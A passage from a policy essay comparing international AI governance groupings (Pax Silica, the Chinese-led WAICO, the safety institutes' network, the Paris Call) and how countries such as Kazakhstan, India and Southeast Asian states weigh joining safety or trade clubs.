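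In June 2026, 35 countries signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). They promised to widen access to computing power and support both open and closed models, and said they want a "pro-growth regulatory environment". That phrase does not forbid safety rules, but a government that disliked the certification scheme's licences could cite it as a reason to refuse them.

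On 15 November, a smaller group of ten countries went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. All ten had joined Pax Silica by February: the seven founders, plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the text does not name China, though it addresses economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers. China's official *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) saw the declaration as an attempt to exclude China and called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

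Much of the money is still only planned. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The system would compare shipping records with customs declarations and use AI to pick out suspicious shipments. Of all Pax Silica's projects, this comes closest to what a safety club would need, because customs officers could use it to look for smuggled chips. By mid-November there was no confirmed contractor.

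Pax Silica restricts its membership as an exclusive safety club would, but it has no safety rules. Its members choose partners they trust and try to depend less on China, but a member could let its developers release any model they liked and still be in good standing.

### The Shanghai organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had joined by early August. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. A Chinese estimate says the members account for nearly half of the world's land and people.

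WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica, with a founding agreement, a decision-making council and a secretariat. China presents it as open to any state. WAICO's first priority is to build AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and easier access to the technology. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, partly through open-source projects. The third is to support the United Nations' work on AI.

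Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that WAICO aims for AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair". But no published term requires members to test models or report accidents, and no benefit depends on doing so. A state whose developers ignored every risk could therefore join on the same terms as one with strict laws.

This could change more easily in WAICO than in Pax Silica, because WAICO's council can set up working groups and invite outside states as observers. A group on testing methods could admit Britain or Japan as an observer, much as Adan and colleagues suggested letting Chinese experts observe the safety institutes' network. But SESEC also says that members with little technical expertise might adopt Chinese standards by default. If those standards copied China's binding rules, they would deal mainly with content and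 do little about catastrophic risk.

### The institutes' network and the Paris Call

The network of AI safety institutes consists of government bodies that study how to test advanced models. Its founding members in November 2024 included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The institutes can compare methods and run joint tests, but they cannot make developers follow a common rule, so members have no obligations to meet and face no penalties.

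Still, the network's work could be useful to either kind of club. A certificate would be worth little if American and Japanese testers measured biological risk in incompatible ways. China's absence from the network is a serious problem for an inclusive club, since Chinese developers would have no reason to trust tests that China did not help design.

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". That phrase lets a company decide that testing is not appropriate for a particular model. The call sets no deadlines and no common limit above which a signatory would have to hold a model back.

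Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the call. OpenAI and Anthropic can still keep their own promises voluntarily, but France and Canada cannot force an American developer to do so. The governments that signed could turn the call into a small safety club by agreeing on a test and a danger threshold, then closing their markets to models that fail. They have not proposed this, and it would be risky because they rely heavily on American models.

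So far, the texts with the most signatories require the least. According to ThePrint, 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, have backed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. One of its seven themes is secure and trusted AI. The declaration is easy to endorse because, like the other texts, it does not define what would count as breaking it.

### Kazakhstan's two signatures

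Kazakhstan is the only country on both membership lists. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later.

The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) explains this as part of the country's "multi-vector" foreign policy of keeping useful relations with rival powers instead of joining one side. Kazakhstan can do this because both sides want what it has. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American civilian reactors received. It also processes metals that the electronics industry needs, and it lies on a trade route between China and Europe.

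The US government did not like the double membership. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement (*US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, Jerusalem Post). The draft says that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones, but it doesn't name China. Reuters could not find out when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the wording first, and the department has not publicly adopted this position.

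A rule like this would make geopolitical alignment a condition of entry, so Kazakhstan could keep every chip secure and still be kept out. Under a conduct rule, Washington would instead ask whether WAICO membership had led Kazakhstan to do something dangerous, such as letting a Chinese company use restricted chips. Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no duty to share data, computing power or controlled technology.

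The American worry has some basis, because WAICO's duties could grow, and a data centre full of Nvidia chips carries risks that a uranium mine does not. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, drew a similar distinction in January, before WAICO existed. Asked about countries close to China, he said minerals and chip manufacturing raised different levels of sensitivity. By that logic, the United States could buy Kazakh minerals freely and put strict conditions on any data centre there, without asking Kazakhstan to leave WAICO.

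One case can't show how most countries would respond to an ultimatum, and the small overlap between the two groupings doesn't mean that the rest have chosen sides. Well over 100 members of the United Nations belong to neither, even counting every EU state as part of Pax Silica. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia did so in February 2026, all with important terms on minerals. All three then joined WAICO, China's organisation. Like Kazakhstan, they are refusing to choose, though their deals with Washington are separate from Pax Silica.

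A government can easily join both Pax Silica and WAICO because neither requires much of its members. If Pax Silica required its members to inspect every large data centre, or WAICO required them to buy Chinese chips, a government would have to decide whether membership was worth it.

### Chips, investment and a voice

The UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, alongside its scientific panel on AI. When the organisers consulted governments and other groups about the Dialogue's priorities, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means developing the skills, computing power and infrastructure a country needs to use AI and develop its own.

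A club offering only safety would attract few governments, though not because they think AI is safe. Most have no frontier developer to regulate, so governments like those of Zambia and Paraguay see dangerous laboratories as someone else's responsibility and the shortage of chips and engineers as their own problem. WAICO's founders seem to have understood this, since they put capacity first.

The European Union has the market and the regulators to help run a club, and it wants to depend less on others. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission argues that joining will strengthen supply chains and contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The United States has signed the same declaration, but Helberg has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and wants countries to rely on partnerships with the United States instead.

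The EU also joined with little public discussion. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticizes member states' ambassadors for approving the step in early June without a debate in the European Parliament or a published assessment of its effects. The ambassadors could do this because the declaration is non-binding. A club with trade bans and inspections would need laws, and Europe's parliaments would want to know what they were getting in return. In the Netherlands, officials and companies already worry that ASML would lose its Chinese customers if exports were limited further.

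India wants access to American technology and a leading role of its own. Pax Silica's founders left it out in December 2025, which drew complaints from opposition politicians in Delhi. It signed on 20 February 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described this as a sign that India and the United States were repairing relations after a difficult year. India brings engineers who design chips and some capacity to process minerals. It is the only one of the five original members of BRICS, the bloc of large emerging economies, that has not joined WAICO. Yet it hosted the summit that produced the New Delhi Declaration, which China endorsed. India would probably accept a US-led club if it had a real part in writing the rules, but would resent one that treated it as a customer.

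Southeast Asian governments have split, not always as one would expect. Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica. Seven others had joined WAICO by early August: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, cites a regional survey in which 76.8 percent of Filipino respondents would choose the United States over China if forced to. In Singapore, 66.3 percent would choose China, up from 47.1 percent a year earlier. Singapore trades heavily with China but lets American forces use its bases, so signing a non-binding American declaration was a way to keep a balance with little commitment.

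The Philippines got something more specific, a 4,000-acre industrial zone for AI and electronics. Simanjuntak argues that joining makes most sense when a country gets a benefit like this that an ordinary trade deal cannot offer. But the zone also drew mass demonstrations in November, which Maxwell (2026) describes in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. Farmers fear losing land, and other critics expect foreign companies to take the country's minerals and leave pollution behind. In May a Philippine official said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff there to have diplomatic immunity. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Governments that saw these protests may ask for more control over any project they host.

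### Can Washington deliver the benefit?

In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Simanjuntak, it gave no warning. It later reversed the decision, but by then India had asked for a promise that this would not happen again, and European leaders were using the episode to argue for relying less on American models.

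The timing was awkward because, that same month, the State Department was gathering signatures for the AI Opportunity statement and bringing the EU into Pax Silica. Four months earlier, at the New Delhi summit, American officials had offered allies AI technologies that the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes as cutting-edge and sovereign.

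A club needs the power to cut off access so that it can punish members that break its rules, but the June order did not depend on anything India or Germany had done. A country that can lose access even while complying has less reason to comply.

The risk of losing access could keep a country out of a club, as an invented example shows. Suppose access to the club's models is worth $100 million a year to the country and following the rules costs $60 million, so joining is worth $40 million. Now suppose the country expects a 25 percent chance each year that Washington will cut it off for reasons unrelated to the rules, and that replacing the models in a hurry would cost $80 million. The expected benefit falls to $75 million, and the expected cost of replacement is $20 million. After paying for compliance, the country would lose $5 million a year on average, so it would stay out. If the club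 guaranteed enough notice to cut the replacement cost to $20 million, joining would be worth $10 million a year.

Members could therefore ask for a written promise of notice, with suspension only for a stated breach. Simanjuntak suggests that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations might win such a guarantee by bargaining as a bloc. She thinks this is unlikely, because the countries with the most minerals, Indonesia and the Philippines, also have the most to gain from separate deals. Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and a model that could suddenly break into banks might well count as one. But a broad exception would again allow suspension without notice. Altman's forum, which would also reward members with access to models, would need to settle the same question.

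Even founding members of Pax Silica can't count on easier access to American chips. Singapore, one of those members, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going there.

China's open-weight models look more dependable by comparison. A Kenyan ministry that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. Xi used WAICO's launch to promote such models as an alternative to American ones. But foreign governments may not be able to get the next version. Reuters also reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, and China has restricted rare earth exports before. Countries that want a secure supply have reason to deal with both powers, which is another argument against a club that forbids it.

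### Which design would they choose?

Most countries could easily comply with the safety rules. Togo, for example, has no laboratory training frontier models, so a duty to license such laboratories would have almost no effect on it. The trade rules would be a much heavier burden, and they differ greatly between the two designs.

Under the certification scheme, members have to refuse AI products from uncertified countries. Indonesia, for example, could join and keep buying Chinese phones and software if China were certified, but would have to stop buying them if China failed to qualify. The scheme is therefore far more attractive to China's trading partners if China is certified. An exclusive club might still allow Chinese products, but Indonesia would have to stop its data centres from renting restricted chips to Chinese companies, and might have to leave WAICO.

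An inclusive club would probably attract more members, but an exclusive one needs fewer, because a handful of countries control the chip supply. The Netherlands and South Korea, which make essential machines and memory, are already in Pax Silica, and Taiwan takes part as an observer. The exclusive approach is weakest on data centres. Malaysia, where Chinese companies have been able to rent chips, belongs to WAICO and not to Pax Silica, so Washington relies on export licences there rather than shared membership.

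Either club could make a better offer by paying for capacity that also improves safety. It might give Kenya computing power and train its engineers to test models. In return, Kenya would agree to keep models that failed the common tests, whether American or Chinese, out of its public services. Kenya would get part of what governments ranked first in the UN consultation, and the club would get another competent tester. Kenya already belongs to both WAICO and the safety institutes' network, so it would not have to change sides. The founders would have to find the money first. Giving countries like Kenya a seat on the board would help show that the tests were not just another way for the large powers to sell their own models.
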